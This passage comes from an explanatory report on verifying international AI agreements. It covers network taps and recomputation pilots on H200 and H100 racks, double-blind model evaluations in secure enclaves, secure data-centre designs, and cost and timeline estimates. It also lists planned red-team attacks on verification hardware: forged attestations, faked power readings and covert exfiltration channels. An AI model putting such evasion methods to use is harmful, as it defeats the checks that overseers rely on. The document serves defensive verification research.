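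Existing agreements offer more direct rewards. Wasil, Reed and colleagues note in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) that the IAEA supports its members' peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban supports the peaceful use of chemistry. An AI agreement could similarly offer members safe applications. Krawec adds that countries must remain in good standing with the IAEA to receive its help, which gives them a reason to comply.

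Smaller countries might also gain some influence over the rules. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these countries could act together as one approver, with the same veto as a major power. They could also trust hardware in which American and Chinese components checked each other, as long as the two powers did not collude. But many may fear that the two would collude, since they could write rules that kept everyone else behind.

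Chips that enforce rules would also make importing countries more dependent. If the major powers had a dispute and let the rules expire, chips in uninvolved countries could lock too. Aarne and Petrie propose a permanent set of basic rules that would always allow small-scale computing and perhaps models already approved as safe, but they expect it to be very difficult to build into the first versions.

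## What has been built, and how soon the rest could follow

Except for location tracking, most of the equipment in these designs has no first version yet. Cankaya wants states to be able to fit network taps to existing data centres within weeks or months, far sooner than new chips could arrive. That target covers installation, but not the time engineers need to develop the equipment and test it by attacking it until both sides trust it. That work has begun on a few racks of chips.

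### Two pilots on working hardware

Amodo Design, the engineering company behind the memory-wipe tests, is building the closest thing so far to Cankaya's system. Its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot that combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with DiFR, the test that distinguishes rounding differences from cheating. Karvonen and colleagues had tested DiFR without taps, and Cankaya and colleagues had tried their gateway only in simulation, so the pilot should show whether recorded traffic is complete enough for reruns to match it. Because Amodo controls both the rack and the taps, the pilot is a poor test of what a dishonest operator could do.

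Some of Amodo Design's other experiments have already revealed problems. The company had to correct its first published wipe times because the calculation had left out part of the security requirement. Its test disk averaged roughly 160 megabytes a second instead of the advertised 4,000. Designs that have not been built probably have similar undiscovered problems.

Amodo also supplied the equipment for *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), which checks an operator's declarations against the electric current an H200 draws. The recordings include training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some, training is hidden inside a declared service to users, as A would try to do in the example.

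Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project in which attackers have a larger role. Lucid, a startup, is fitting equipment to two servers with eight H100 chips each. The servers belong to a government-funded research institute, which will keep using them for its ordinary work. The institute also directs the team that tries to break the system, and it won't show Lucid the test plan in advance. Lucid and the institute will publish the results even if the attacks succeed.

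The first version is meant to prove where the chips are, how the institute uses them and which model they have loaded. It has four main parts:

- A control board starts before the rest of the server, checks the built-in software of the other components and signs the power readings.
- The server's processors and AI chips attest to the software and the model they have loaded.
- A programmable network card and a second device restrict the traffic. They commit to measurements of it, such as its volume, but not to its contents.
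- A separate computer compares this evidence with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt.

The attackers will try to forge attestations, fake power readings, replace the memory chip that holds built-in software, and send data out through covert channels. One of Lucid's targets is to estimate the amount of computing from power readings to within 10%. In A's cluster, an error of that size could hide the work of 2,000 chips if A pushed every reading in the same direction. The other evidence would then have to reveal the hidden work.

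B would learn less from Lucid's first version than from Cankaya's system. Lucid's version doesn't record the contents of the traffic, so B could not pick out an old answer and rerun the job. B would also have to trust the chipmaker's attestation. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation during the project's 18 months, but warns that the outcome will not be "a treaty-grade verification stack". It describes scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips as unsolved, mainly because of the number of devices and the difficulty of proving that each one is installed correctly.

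### Running agreed code on private data

Confidential computing is further along. In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tested it with the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. In a real evaluation, the institute would want to hide its test questions from Anthropic, and Anthropic would want to hide its model from the institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

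1. Each side provides a fake version of its secret in the same format as the real one.
2. A researcher uses the fakes to write a test program, and adds rules about who may see the result.
3. Both sides read the program and sign it. An attestation service confirms that the protected environment is running the software they expect.
4. The real model and questions enter the environment in encrypted form. The program runs and sends the result to the researcher, and the environment then shuts down and erases what is left.

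The 2019 model GPT-2 and five rows from a set of biology questions, all public, stood in for the secrets. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call, but only 71 seconds of that was computing time. The human work would be manageable for B's 3,000 daily checks, because A and B could approve one program and run it on every record. But two rival governments would probably need much longer than half an hour to agree on that program.

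A trial with real secrets followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the evaluation group AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) explains that the testers could not see the model's weights and Google could not see the questions. The test ran on Google's cloud, so the testers were keeping secrets from the company that owned the computers. B would be in a similar position if it ran confidential tests in A's building, except that A might be willing to attack the chips physically.

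Harack (2026) had argued in *AI Verification* a few months earlier that the first demonstration's approach "could be applied at scale today". The Gemini trial supports this for commercial evaluations, though it involved one of Google's smaller models. Larger models need many chips, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between those chips might reveal secrets. Harack would not rely on confidential computing against a determined effort by the United States or China. A successful evaluation also does not show that A is running the model that passed.

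### A data centre that protects its owner

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, describes a design for data centres that run trained models, which is meant to protect them against the most capable states. The design uses data diodes and divides the computers into isolated parts, so that an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest. For the most sensitive components, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the design does what its specification requires.

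RAND thinks builders could start now with proven technology and recommends detailed designs and prototypes. The owner would have to tolerate few outside connections, fixed software and strict limits on who may enter, so RAND recommends these buildings for national security and emergency response rather than general use.

The auditing environment in Cankaya's design also needs one-way links and simple components for its most sensitive tasks, so its builders could borrow from RAND's design. But RAND's design has to satisfy only the owner, who chooses the components and knows what the computers are running. It would give a rival no evidence of either. Strong protection could even make verification harder. Participants at the Berkeley workshop that Cankaya reported on found a possible conflict between taps, which have to yield readable records, and the encryption of network traffic under Security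 Level 5, the standard RAND's design is meant to meet. They discussed ways around it.

### Testing the estimates

The main designs differ in what they need before anyone can use them:

| Design | Time | Cost | New AI chips? | Least-tested part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on existing chips | Harack: enough to start now | Trask and colleagues: less than 5% of performance | No, if the chips already have the feature | Resistance to a state that owns the building |
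| Guarantee processors in sealed enclosures | Petrie and Aarne: 3.7 to 7.9 years, or 2 to 4 for a version on network cards | Baker and colleagues: $120 billion to replace four million chips | Yes, except for the network card version | Enclosures around AI chips |
| Network taps and a sealed auditing environment | Cankaya and colleagues: a few months for a demonstration of the gateway | Cankaya: less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost for the taps | No | The auditing environment |
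| Commitments checked in a neutral data centre | Harack and colleagues: within five years of serious effort | IFP, citing RAND: $37–50 million for a small secure data centre | No | Security against both states |
| Counting chips and slowing the links between them | Scher and Thiergart: inspectors could start counting now | Mainly inspectors and new cabling | No | Whether newer training methods can cope with slow links |

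These times measure different things. A demonstration gateway built in a few months would still have to withstand attacks, and Lucid Computing has allowed 18 months for this kind of work on only 16 chips. If that period began in late summer 2026, it would end in early 2028. Lucid cites a progress review by Amodo, which found significant progress on the algorithms for rerunning jobs but much less on turning them into a system. The review rated the security of the checking computers, proof of correct tap installation, and physical security as "not on track". Attack tests on recomputation had not started.

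Installation time depends on where the devices go. A's 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 servers like Lucid's. If a joint team could fit and check ten a day, it would need 250 working days, or about a year. Taps around 50 groups of 400 chips would take the same team a week if each group needed only one device and each device took as long as a server. "Weeks or months" is therefore plausible for installing taps at the boundary, once the equipment exists and both sides have accepted it.

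Two or three years from today's prototypes seems more realistic, and only if the attack tests go well and both states already have safe sources of their own processors. Harack similarly expects a robust system to take "a few years". Retrofitting would be much faster than replacing every AI chip, but it might not be much faster than the network card version of the guarantee processor.

The cost claims hold up better. At the $30,000 a chip that Baker and colleagues assume, A's chips are worth $600 million. Measured against that sum, the extra equipment would cost roughly:

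- less than 0.01% for taps at the boundary
- 0.1% to 0.5% for shielding and filters, according to MIRI's survey
- at least 1.5% for the auditing environment, if it needs three modern racks at the price of more than $3 million each that IFP gives

The total of around 2% is well below Cankaya's ceiling of 10%, though above the ideal of 1%. It excludes guards, engineering and the secure room around the racks. If the auditing environment cost as much as RAND's small data centre, it would add 6% to 8% instead of 1.5%. The percentage would fall for a cluster five times as large, because B would not need to check more records.

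Cankaya's figure for taps also covers only the boundary. Taps on the internal networks would probably have to arrive in stages.

A treaty would add less than the full $120 billion cost of new chips. Owners replace AI chips every few years anyway, so the only added costs would be the new security hardware and any early replacements.

### Who pays

Philanthropy supports much of this work. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. RAND paid for its study from gifts, grants and its own income. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, initiated the Berkeley workshop. Google, Microsoft and Meta were among OpenMined's early supporters, so some of the money comes from companies whose models the software may help to check.

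Governments have contributed on a smaller scale, for example through the institute that hosts Lucid's servers. NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both the developer's model and the data owner's secrets.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, asked the US government in August 2026 to do much more. By its count, barely 50 people in the world work on technical AI verification, and most of the promising technologies have no working prototype. Hardware is a large part of the problem, because a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, while OpenMined's entire grant would buy about three racks.

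IFP's main proposals for verification are:

- A consortium of government, companies and philanthropies would set goals, award grants and give researchers access to AI hardware. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would lead it together with industry.
- The consortium would offer prizes for well-defined problems, such as recognising a workload from power readings or speeding up zero-knowledge proofs.
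- It would also build a pilot data centre to find out whether the parts work together at a reasonable cost.
- The Pentagon's research agency DARPA would pay for complete prototypes, as its predecessor did for detecting nuclear tests, and the National Science Foundation would fund the basic science.
- Intelligence agencies would improve their ability to find foreign data centres and learn what they are doing, without the other country's cooperation.

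A larger contest would come closer to the conditions of a treaty. Each team would run real AI jobs on its own small cluster and make mock agreements with the other teams. A team could win money by cheating without being caught or by proving that another team had cheated. The clusters would use less than a megawatt, enough for at most about 800 of the most power-hungry chips, so the contest would not show whether the methods work at A's scale. But it would give skilled people a reason to look for weaknesses in the designs, which have had very little such scrutiny.

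IFP also wants intelligence agencies to test the pilot data centre by attacking it. Few other organisations have the skills to do this, but an agency that found a flaw might prefer to keep it secret and use it against a rival. A public report of no flaws would therefore give China only weak evidence that the data centre is secure.

Chinese officials may also object to the rest of IFP's package, which calls for the United States to tighten chip controls and extend its lead, partly to gain leverage in negotiations. IFP also proposes that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. If Chinese engineers joined only after an American consortium had settled the design, they would have to examine it from the beginning, which could add years to the schedule.

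An agreement might also come before the equipment is ready. IFP expects governments would then have to rely on their intelligence agencies and on blunter measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres.
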